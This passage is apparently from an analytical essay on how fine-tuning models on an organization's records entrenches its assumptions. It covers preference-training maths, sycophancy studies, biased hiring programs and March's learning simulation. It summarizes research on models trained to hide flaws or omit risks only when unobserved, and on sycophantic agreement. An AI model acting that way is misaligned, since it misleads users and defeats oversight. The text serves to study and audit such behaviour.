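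Staff might well prefer the tuned model because more of its warnings would be right. Suppose they submit 2,000 memos a year, and 100 are flawed. At the rates above, the general model would give 450 warnings, of which 70 would be right, or about 16%. The tuned model would give 188 warnings, of which 55 would be right, or about 29%, but it would miss 15 more flawed memos a year. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with an hour spent on a false alarm. A satisfaction survey would probably favor the tuned model, since staff notice false alarms every week and may never learn about a flaw that nobody caught.

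The way a memo presents its reasoning can also affect the test result. In *MedPhysBench*, three models detected significantly more errors when they saw only the final result. A plausible chain of steps may lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. The hospital could give each model some of the recommendations without the familiar arguments that come before them.

### Cutting off the archive before an assumption failed

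Planting flaws requires somebody to already know which assumptions are false. A tester can partly get around this by training a model only on documents written before some date, then asking it to review later plans whose outcomes are now known. If summer became the hospital's busiest season in 2018, the training documents could stop in 2015 and the plans could come from 2019. The tester can then check the model's warnings against what happened rather than against the hospital's opinion of itself.

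*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) shows that this is workable with real hospital notes. The researchers turned notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of patient records, into questions about the future. For each question, the model is given only notes written before a certain time, and the answer comes from later notes. They used the questions to train a model to make predictions and didn't test for entrenchment, but splitting the notes by date in this way would suit such a test. The test would still miss outcomes that staff never recorded because they didn't think they mattered, which is where a blind spot might be.

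The Army's sustainment manual could be the basis for a military version of this test. The 2019 edition replaced publications from 2012, and Fogg's foreword describes a shift of attention toward large-scale war. A tester could train one copy of a general model on the older publications, ask it and an unmodified copy to review supply plans for a large war, and compare their warnings. The 2019 manual could not be the only answer key, because it is also doctrine and may have its own faults.

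Hindsight is a problem for any such test. A general model from 2026 has probably read about the heatwaves that came after 2015, no matter when the hospital's archive ends. The tuned model starts from the same weights, so both have this advantage, and the difference between their scores still shows the effect of fine-tuning. But neither score would show how well the model could have warned the hospital at the time, unless the general model's training data also ended before the assumption failed.

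Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 136 military scenarios in *WARBENCH* from real conflicts since 1945. To limit hindsight, they replaced the names of countries, places and weapon systems with general descriptions. They also gave models the opening of each scenario and discarded scenarios that the models could continue from memory. A second, statistical check for memorized text worked only on open models, because it uses the probability a model gives to each word.

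If a hospital disguised its plans in this way, replacing the house terms and formats would make it harder for a model to recognize the events. But house language may also bring out the tuned model's habits, as Chinese prompts brought out the slant of state media, so it would be safer to run the test both with and without the house language.

*WARBENCH* also measures how often decisions comply with international humanitarian law, a standard outside military doctrine. Decisions by small models designed for use in the field violated that law in almost 70% of cases. With an outside standard like this, a scorer can mark an answer wrong even if it follows the manual exactly. A hospital might use patients' survival or how many hours ambulances spend waiting.

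### Auditing the training data and the model

An auditor can find some problems before training starts by taking one assumption at a time, counting the documents that state it, rely on it, question it or contradict it, and noting their dates. Ruiz and Sell published a useful first step, a breakdown of the Army corpus by type of document. Regulations supplied 20% of the tokens, technical publications 19%, and the Army's 16 top-level doctrine publications only 1%. None of the named categories consists of accident investigations, reviews after operations or criticism from outside the Army. Some of the documents might still include such material, but the corpus probably contains far more instructions than accounts of how instructions failed.

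The audit also has to cover how engineers process the documents. When Ruiz and Sell's team generated their question-and-answer pairs, they instructed the model not to add information or use phrases such as "based on the text". This makes the answers read naturally, but it also turns "according to the manual, X" into "X", so the tuned model learns the statement but not its source. Park and colleagues let the model that wrote their training answers consult related passages, but instructed it to follow the original passage if they conflicted. That rule prevents muddled answers, but it also keeps disagreements between documents out of the training examples. In the hospital, a pair based on a staffing report would give "winter" as the answer even if the software had found the emergency department's dissent.

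Park and colleagues discarded 15% of their passages based on scores for clean text and usefulness for learning doctrine. This filtering improved the test results, but an unusual or critical passage might score badly on usefulness, so an auditor should also read a sample of what the filter removed.

An audit of the data can't show what a model learned from it, and asking the finished model may not show it either. A tuned model might raise every doubt in a formal test and leave the same doubts out in daily work. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a method for habits that appear only in some settings. They fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the habit but let only a small share of the trainable numbers change. A model that already has the habit somewhere should pick it up faster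 than one that doesn't. Their measure is

$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the habit after training with a share $p$ of the numbers free to change, and $e(1)$ is the result when all of them can change. If all can change, every model learns the habit, and if too few can, none does. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues tried this on five copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One copy ignored logical flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Ten ways of provoking the models failed to distinguish these copies from honest ones, but fine-tuning only 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five habits. The method also worked on seven models from another research group when the fine-tuning examples were only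 related to the hidden habit, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the habit exactly.

For the hospital, an auditor could write several hundred replies that approve a plan without mentioning an obvious danger, then fine-tune the general and the tuned model on them in this limited way. If the tuned model picked up the habit faster, that would suggest it already did this in some settings. But it might also learn faster just because the examples were about hospitals, so the auditor would need to teach both models a harmless habit for comparison, using similar hospital examples. The harmless habits Kane and colleagues used were answering in Greek and filling replies with references to birds. They have not yet compared the method with other audits under realistic conditions, and did not test it on a model trained on an organization's own archive.

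## How staff ratings and past decisions carry bias into a model

An organization's beliefs can enter a model through staff ratings and past decisions as well as through documents. Staff can compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and engineers can use old cases as questions, with the organization's decisions as the answers. These records can pass on an institutional assumption without stating it, as long as people relied on it when they rated answers or decided cases.

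### From votes to weights

Suppose a model writes two reviews of the invented hospital's July staffing plan. The first follows the hospital's usual view that winter is the busy season and approves the plan, while the second warns about heatwaves. Ten staff members read both, and eight prefer the first.

Preference training usually turns such votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the scoring formula from the first section. If $P$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the gap between the two scores is

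$$r(a)-r(b) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $P = 0.8$, the gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

Engineers then train the model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the theoretical optimum of this trade-off. If $\pi_0$ stands for the starting model's probabilities and $\pi^*$ for the optimal ones, the odds between the two answers become

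$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the last factor is $e^{10 \ln 4} = 4^{10}$, or about a million. Suppose the model could write only these two reviews and initially wrote the orthodox one 1% of the time. At the optimum, it would write the dissenting one about once in 10,600 tries. Even if only 55% of the staff had preferred the orthodox review, the odds of the model writing it would have grown about sevenfold.

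*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate set of scores. For each pair, it lowers

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $m$ measures how far it has moved toward the preferred answer. With an 80–20 vote, the average loss is lowest when $\beta m = \ln 4$. That makes $m$ about 13.9, which again multiplies the odds by a million.

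The factor of a million shows which way training pushes a model, but a real model will move much less. The formula assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, as Shapira and colleagues note, whereas engineers have limited comparisons and computing power. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so a change that favors the orthodox review may make other answers worse. Engineers also choose to stop early. Park and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 when they trained their military model, but they went through the pairs only once, with a learning rate one-sixteenth of the one they had used for continued pretraining.

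If all ten staff members had chosen the orthodox review, the formula would set no limit, because $\ln(1/0)$ is infinite, and only the early stop would keep the dissenting review from disappearing.

The effect of preference training also depends on how likely the model already is to give an answer. A small change in an answer's log-odds changes its probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model gives that answer half the time and about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time. Light preference training should therefore have little effect on a general model that almost always says heatwaves increase hospital admissions. It should have more effect on questions about the organization's internal affairs, about which a general model has little information.

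### Two military models trained to follow doctrine

Park and colleagues built their preference data without any staff ratings. They took 20,000 questions from their training set, each with an answer that a language model had written from a source passage, and marked all of those answers as preferred. The same model then wrote a fluent but worse answer to each question, with one of four faults:

- it left out important conditions or steps;
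- it was too generic;
- it added claims that the source did not support;
- it confused roles, procedures or equipment.

About 19,000 pairs remained after filtering. These pairs are a reasonable way to teach accuracy, but the preferred answer always follows the passage, so none of them rewards a well-argued disagreement with it. An answer that used outside knowledge to dispute the passage would most resemble the third fault, unsupported claims.

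One published example from the wider question set is about what real-time data sharing across air, land, sea, space and cyber forces implies for US deterrence. The answer given is that it strengthens deterrence, with a field test as the demonstration. A sceptical officer might object that a field test can show that data moves quickly but not that this deters an adversary. Nearly two-thirds of the question set comes from official defense news and press releases, which seldom include such objections.

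The 19,000 military pairs made up less than 7% of the preference data. The rest were general pairs, some of which may reward disagreement. Park and colleagues added the military pairs so that general preference training would not weaken what the model had learned about defense. They didn't measure whether preference training changed how often the model disputed a premise.

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, describe a planning system that rewards doctrine more openly. During pretraining, they add a penalty to the next-word loss:

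$$0.15 \times \lVert E_{\text{output}} - E_{\text{doctrine}} \rVert.$$

Each $E$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so the penalty grows as the model's output moves away from the principles of doctrine. A plan based on a misunderstanding of a principle could get the same penalty as one that drops the principle for a good reason.

Senior officers then compared 12,340 pairs of plans, judging them on both quality and adherence to doctrine. If a plan is better because it departs from doctrine, the two criteria conflict, and a single vote doesn't show which one the officer put first. Separate votes on each criterion would have kept that information.

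There is a good case for some of this training, because the doctrine includes the laws of armed conflict, and a planning model shouldn't be inventive about those. But the paper also warns that major doctrine updates come every five to seven years while transformative technologies appear every 18 to 24 months, and that adversaries can exploit outdated assumptions in the meantime. Training for consistency with current doctrine would make that problem worse.

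Imanov and colleagues' results are hard to believe. They describe 2 billion tokens of training text but say they processed 2.048 trillion, which would take about a thousand passes over the text. Their paper, from January 2026, also lists a version from the last quarter of that year. The paper is better evidence of what designers may choose to reward than of the effects of rewarding it.

### Whether human ratings teach a model to agree

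Most of the research on biased ratings concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than tell the truth. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that was too flattering to be reliable.

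Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more variable than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade the answers in three large sets of ratings. The model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and, separately, whether the claim deserved endorsement.

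| Ratings | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 |

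The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. The last column is more worrying because it covers cases where the user was wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favored answers that went along with false claims about morals or relationships, whereas the Community Alignment annotators slightly favored answers that did not. The datasets differ in their questions as well as their raters, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train any models on these ratings.

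Shapira and colleagues studied the next stage, the scoring models that engineers fit to ratings. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available scoring models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, which were the majority.

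Written grading rules can also favor agreement, even when no human votes on the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rules for grading answers on values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model on rules that emphasized each of 20 values, and other copies on rules that favored the opposite. After 10 steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

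The researchers picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause the problem, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a hospital that grades answers on whether they are "constructive" or "aligned with policy" could cause a similar problem without meaning to.

Sycophancy and entrenchment are different problems and can work against each other. A sycophantic model approves the July plan for a manager who believes in the winter rush, but it also agrees with a nurse who doubts it. An entrenched model gives both of them the hospital's view. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement because they like answers that seem supportive of the user, or because they like answers that match their own beliefs. From the first preference the model learns to agree with whoever is asking, and from the second it learns the raters' beliefs. A tester could tell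 sycophancy from entrenchment by asking the same question once as a believer and once as a doubter.

### When the raters share an employer

None of these studies used raters from the organization whose beliefs were being tested, so what follows is inference.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favor agreement most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers should weaken the effect. Another rater on a public website may well hold different beliefs, but in a hospital planning office the other rater is a colleague who learned the job from the same manual. Separating the two roles there would do little to correct a mistake both people share, even though the process would look independent.

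Reviewers' worries about their careers could add to the effect. Suppose 60% of the hospital's reviewers prefer the orthodox review and 40% prefer the dissenting one, but half of the dissenters vote for the orthodox review because their manager can see the ratings. The recorded vote is then 80–20. At the theoretical optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 vote would multiply the odds of the orthodox review over the dissenting one by about 58, and an 80–20 vote would multiply them by about a million. Real training would shrink both effects, but it could not distinguish sincere votes from cautious ones.

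An approval chain can have the same result even when no one is afraid. A planner who has seen a director delete every remark about summer may mark such remarks down to save time, and the rating then predicts what the director will sign.

Staff ratings might instead contain doubts that never reached the archive, because staff know better than outsiders where a manual fails and no editor reviews a private vote. An organization could check this fairly easily by having staff rate the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, once under their names and once anonymously. If the anonymous ratings were more favorable to dissent, the named ratings would be poor training data.

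Models may also agree more readily with people who seem closed to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with users who showed different degrees of openness to it. The models wrongly agreed in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed and in 14.0% when the user seemed open. Senior staff who write as if a decision is final may therefore get the least criticism, and if they also rate the answers, their ratings could reinforce the pattern.

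### Past decisions as the right answers

The classic case of a program built to copy an organization's decisions long predates language models. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that he studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982, the program was doing all of the initial selection.

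The program reproduced the selectors' discrimination. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected bias that was already there. The school admitted more students with non-European names than most London medical schools, 12% compared with 5% at Westminster.

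Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the problem in 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls seeing an administrator, William Evans, use the program and asking him to change two entries on an application. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman with the same record, which meant rejection. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, whose inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988.

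The program was a success by the school's own measure, which was agreement with the selectors. A tuned model would succeed in the same way if an engineer trained it on some past decisions and tested it on others. A committee of senior staff had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier says colleagues ostracized him after the report and told him he had given up any chance of a professorship, although he later got one. This is one person's account of one school, but it shows why a record of staff opinion might contain few objections.

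The program did make the bias easier to prove, because an investigator could run the same applicant through it twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. The selectors would have noticed the repetition. An auditor can run the same test on a tuned model thousands of times.

Amazon's recruiting tool is a more recent example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been building it since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from patterns in CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015, Amazon had realized that the tool was not rating applicants for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

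Leaving out the applicant's sex would not have stopped Amazon's hiring tool from discriminating against women. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges. The tool was also returning results almost at random when Amazon closed the project, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

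Both programs produced scores, so they are analogies for a language model, not direct evidence about one. A tuned model that writes a paragraph about each applicant would be harder to check, because the paragraph could give a respectable reason for a biased decision.

### The outcomes that nobody saw

Training on how decisions turned out would be an obvious improvement, but an organization learns the outcomes of only the options it chose, a problem known as *selective labels*.

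St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places, or 1,800 a year. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those. But it could observe only how the 150 or so who enrolled did as students there. If $Y$ is 1 for an applicant who would qualify as a doctor and 0 otherwise, the share of all applicants who would qualify is

$$P(Y{=}1) = P(\text{in})\,P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{in}) + P(\text{out})\,P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{out}).$$

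Suppose 135 of the school's 150 students qualified. The school's files don't show how many of the other 1,650 applicants would have qualified, so the true share of all 1,800 applicants who would qualify could be anything from 7.5%, if none of the others would have, to 99.2%, if all of them would have. More years of records wouldn't narrow this range, because every year's records lack the same information.

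A model trained on these outcomes has to base its predictions about everyone else on the people who got in. That can hide the school's blind spots. If the school had never admitted anyone from a certain kind of college, its records would include no such student succeeding, and the model would have no evidence for recommending one.

The invented hospital has cut staff every July for years, so its files don't show how July goes with a full team. If patients waited longer each July, the files can't show how much of the delay the cuts caused. A model trained on those files could predict July's waiting times accurately and still be no help in deciding whether to cut staff.

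### Current models and hiring

Researchers have not yet produced a good modern counterpart to St George's by training a large language model on an organization's real hiring decisions and comparing it with the general model. The closest clinical evidence is Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' study of chest-scan reports. Models trained on radiologists' reports mostly missed rare conditions, but the study concerned what radiologists wrote rather than which treatments they chose.

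A hiring study shows how much an employer's own text can change a model's decision, even without training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave general models CVs that differed only in details such as the applicant's name, then compared how often each group got an interview, the same kind of check that Collier made in 1986. The models treated the groups almost equally when simple prompts warned against bias.

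The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same warnings, interview rates now differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favored Black applicants over white applicants or women over men. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

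The bias ran in the opposite direction from the cases at St George's and Amazon. If a company trained one of these models on old decisions biased against women, it would combine two opposing biases, and nobody could predict the result without testing. The biases might roughly cancel out on average but still leave large errors for particular jobs. The study also gives reason for caution when comparing a tuned model with a general one, because a few paragraphs of company text in the prompt alone can change the result.

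### Improving the feedback

Scoring answers against outcomes is the strongest remedy where it is possible, because the score doesn't depend on staff approval. The hospital could reward a model for reviews that correctly predicted a bed shortage. The clinical project that turned patient notes into questions about later notes similarly used events as its answer key.

The outcome has to be independent of the people whose judgment is in question. A company that trains a hiring model on later promotions has only replaced one set of its managers' opinions with another. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, and a wise decision can turn out badly by chance.

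Selective labels need a different solution, which is to sometimes choose the option the organization would normally reject. Lowry and Macpherson mention that early selection for medical jobs can be fairly random anyway, because so many suitable candidates remain after the exceptional ones. A school could make that randomness deliberate by drawing lots for a few places among borderline applicants and tracking how they do. In a few years it would have evidence about people it used to turn away. This works for frequent, low-risk decisions, such as whether to fully staff some hospital wards in July. It doesn't work for a military campaign, because an army can't fight the same campaign twice to compare the results.

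Many applicants whom St George's rejected presumably trained at other schools, which may have their results on file. These applicants would not be a random sample of everyone rejected, but their results would be better than no data.

Changing the raters is easier. Software can hide from them who wrote an answer, which office it came from and which answer matches current policy. It can also hide individual votes from managers. This should reduce career pressure, but it won't correct a belief that all the raters sincerely hold. For that, the organization needs outsiders, such as former staff, patients, or planners from another hospital. They cost more, may need security clearance, and will sometimes reject a sound rule because they don't know the reason for it. They have their own biases too, as the Chatbot Arena votes show. One compromise is to have staff check the facts in each answer and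 outsiders judge whether its objections are reasonable.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the scores instead, by subtracting a fixed amount from an answer's score if the answer agrees with a user who is wrong. They work out the smallest deduction that would stop training from making such agreement more common, but they haven't tested it in training. The method also requires someone to know which beliefs are wrong, so it could help only with blind spots that the hospital has already found.

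Another option is to keep the disagreement between raters in the data. Many projects record only the winner of each comparison, so an 80–20 vote and a 51–49 vote become the same label. Suppose the hospital collects ten comparisons between orthodox and dissenting reviews of one plan. In nine of them, staff prefer the orthodox review by 60–40. In the tenth, the dissenting review makes such a good case that it wins 99–1. A count of winners gives nine to one for orthodoxy. But in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, gentle training follows the average of the log-odds, as long as the scores can reproduce the raters' choices:

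$$\frac{9 \times \ln(60/40) - \ln(99/1)}{10} \approx \frac{3.65 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09.$$

The negative result means that training on the full votes would push the model slightly toward dissent. One argument that almost everyone finds convincing can outweigh nine mild preferences, but only if the hospital has kept the vote counts.

Keeping the vote counts doesn't guarantee that the model will produce a minority view. With an 80–20 vote and $\beta = 0.1$, the theoretical optimum still almost eliminates the dissenting review. At $\beta = 1$, a model that started at even odds would write it 20% of the time, which matches the vote, but a manager who asks once would still have an 80% chance of not seeing the objection. The stronger penalty also limits every other improvement the ratings could bring.

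It may be better to fit separate scores for separate groups of raters. If the emergency department prefers the dissenting review and the finance office prefers the orthodox one, the software can show the manager both reviews and which group preferred each. But each group supplies fewer votes, so some apparent disagreements will be noise. The groups also have to differ in what they know about the question. If the planning office were split into two teams, both sets of scores would reflect the same belief about winter.

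## What happens when a model's output returns to the organization

The invented hospital's tuned model can also write the next staffing report. Suppose the report names winter as the busiest season, as the old reports do, and a manager who shares that belief signs it. The report goes into the archive, where other planners cite it. When an engineer next trains the model, the report is part of the training data. The archive now contains more support for the winter assumption, although nobody has checked any admission records.

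The cycle has four steps: a model drafts text, staff approve it, people or programs use it as a reference, and engineers train a later model on it. The cycle can do harm even without the last step, because a model that only uses retrieval can find its own earlier draft in the archive and cite it as a source. The drafts can also look like independent evidence when they aren't. If ten departments use the same model to write their reports, an auditor who counts documents will find ten that make the same claim, even though one model wrote them all.

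Approval interrupts the cycle only when the reviewer knows something that the model got wrong. A manager will probably correct a wrong number of beds, but has no reason to question the winter assumption if they share it.

### AI in Army doctrine writing

Parts of this cycle exist in the US Army. Its Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate writes the manuals that guide how soldiers operate. According to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*, the directorate was training its writers in early 2026 to use approved AI tools, including for generating ideas. Task & Purpose reported that the same tools were spreading to doctrine authors at other Army centers.

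The tools had contributed little text by then. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, said he gave one of them some initial thoughts and got back three paragraphs, of which the writers used one sentence. Richard Creed, the directorate's head, said people would review every line a model produced.

Writers also use the tools to search hundreds of texts for historical examples of a point of doctrine, and these examples may influence a manual more than a single sentence does. A writer who asks for a battle that illustrates a principle probably won't get the battles in which commanders followed the principle and lost. Human researchers can also overlook those battles, but a fast search makes it easier to stop at the first good example.

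While writers were developing a test on doctrine, a tool used an outdated manual, and the Army said the mistake was caught only because the user was an expert on the topic. An expert can recognize an outdated manual fairly easily by comparing it with the newer one, but knowing the current manual well won't help them find any false assumption it contains.

The Army is building another way to deliver its approved doctrine, which is meant to serve as reference text. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* describes a system meant to give soldiers instant answers from the doctrine library and from other soldiers' experience. That experience could include disagreements that the manuals leave out.

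The public record doesn't show the final step, training a model on the doctrine these tools help write. The Army research center trained TRACLM on doctrine, but that was before the directorate adopted the tools. A photo caption by Stenson in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) mentions a custom tool in Army Vantage, the Army's data platform, and Soldier Systems reports plans for a purpose-made one. Creed says the tools under development can access the databases his writers need, which sounds like retrieval. None of these accounts mentions training a model on doctrine.

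| Link in the cycle | Does the Army have it? |
|---|---|
| A model drafts text | Yes, but it had drafted very little by early 2026 |
| Staff approve it | Yes, with a promise of line-by-line review |
| Others use it as a reference | Yes, and VICTOR would make this faster |
| Engineers train a later model on it | Not on the public evidence |

Doctrine also changes in response to events outside the archive. The U.S. Army says in *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* that soldiers' experience with new drones now guides rapid updates. If a tactic fails in the field, doctrine writers learn something they could not have learned by redrafting.

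### March's model of organizational learning

Organizations taught their members mistaken beliefs long before they had language models. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple computer simulation of how an organization and its members learn from each other. It has four rules:

1. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, each set at random.
2. Each of 50 people has a belief about every fact, which is yes, no or no opinion, also at random. The organization has a *code*, meaning its procedures, norms and received wisdom, which starts with no opinion on anything.
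3. In each round, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's view with probability $p_1$.
4. In the same round, the code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it adopts their view with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

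Suppose five people are right more often than the code, and four of them disagree with it about which season is busiest. Then $k = 4 - 1 = 3$, and with $p_2 = 0.5$ the code changes on that point 87.5% of the time.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality. The code improves only by copying the beliefs of people who are right more often than it is, and it copies their mistakes too. Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code, and after that nothing can change, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

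Across 80 runs of each version of March's simulation, the organization ended up with the most accurate beliefs when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code. Learning quickly from the code helps each person at first, because the code soon becomes more accurate than the average member. But it also removes the disagreements that allow the code to improve.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced this to a case that can be solved by hand. There is one fact, the code is wrong about it, and only one person is right. In each round, the code learns from that person with probability $q$, and the person gives in to the code with probability $p$. If both happen in the same round, the correct belief has still reached the code. The situation continues unchanged with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so the chance that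 the correct belief eventually prevails is

$$q\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big[(1-p)(1-q)\big]^t = \frac{q}{p+q-pq}.$$

If the hospital's code learns and its one correct planner gives in with the same probability of 0.1 per round, the planner's view prevails 53% of the time. This falls to 18% if the planner's probability of giving in is 0.5, and to 11% if it is 0.9. The number of other staff does not affect these figures.

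Slow learners help a great deal. Under Jo's equations, if two correct planners each give in with probability 0.5, their view has a 23% chance. If one gives in with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the average is the same but the chance rises to 53%, nearly all of it due to the planner who rarely gives in. March found the same pattern in the full simulation: a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average. The fast learners benefited from the slow ones, but the slow ones did not benefit from the fast, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly.

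Some turnover also helped when people learned quickly from the code. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they disagreed with the code more often and were occasionally right. When people learned slowly, turnover made the code worse.

The hospital's problem is closest to another version of March's simulation, in which each fact about reality had a 2% chance of flipping each round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose, then fell until it was no better than guessing. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

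### What a tuned model might do to the learning rates

Applying this to tuned models is an inference, because none of the studies here measured these learning rates in a real office before and after it adopted a tuned model.

People would probably learn from the code faster with a tuned model. A new planner used to pick up the hospital's beliefs over months, from colleagues who didn't all agree. With the model, the planner could get the official view in seconds, in the same form as everyone else. Fast and slow learners would then differ less, and newcomers would have less time to question the official view before adopting it.

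The effect on how fast the code learns is harder to predict. An engineer can retrain a model much faster than a committee can revise a manual. But March's code learns only from people who know more than it does, while next-word training gives the most weight to whatever text fills the most pages. If most of those pages are the model's own approved drafts, the code is largely learning from itself.

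A model could also have the opposite effect. The general model's knowledge comes from outside the hospital, so the model could act like a steady supply of recruits. March's recruits helped even though their beliefs were random. Whether a tuned model still has this effect depends on how much of its outside knowledge it still uses after training.

Written procedures may preserve more of a model's outside knowledge than fine-tuning does. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes storing an organization's practices as separate units that AI agents consult. It acknowledges March's warning that organizations can become increasingly efficient at inferior practices. But when no unit exists for a task, the agent uses its general reasoning. A fine-tuned model has no such clear boundary between the organization's practices and the rest of what it has learned.

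### Simulations that add AI

The main simulation that adds AI to March's model is fairly optimistic. *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) added machine-learning systems to the model. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023) explains that these systems take in knowledge from people, learn independently, and contribute what they learn to the organization's code. Systems that could learn well from the start reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. They also helped in changing environments, provided that people kept exploring and the organization quickly adopted the beliefs of those who knew most.

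These results depend on the systems learning something the organization doesn't already believe, which a model tuned on an archive may not do. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, warns that systems that only imitate and reinforce past human behavior could discourage exploration and stop both people and the systems from learning.

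Sturm's dissertation also describes a real case at an investment firm, where human traders began to see advice from an automated trading system. The share of their trades that matched its advice rose from 5.3% to 34.0%, and the combined performance of the traders and the system improved. But the system had learned from thousands of trades with measured results, which the hospital's reports lack. The traders also kept trying methods the system hadn't recommended, which gave it new data. Even in the trading case, Sturm expects people and machines to become more alike as they share what they know, which would reduce the benefit over time.

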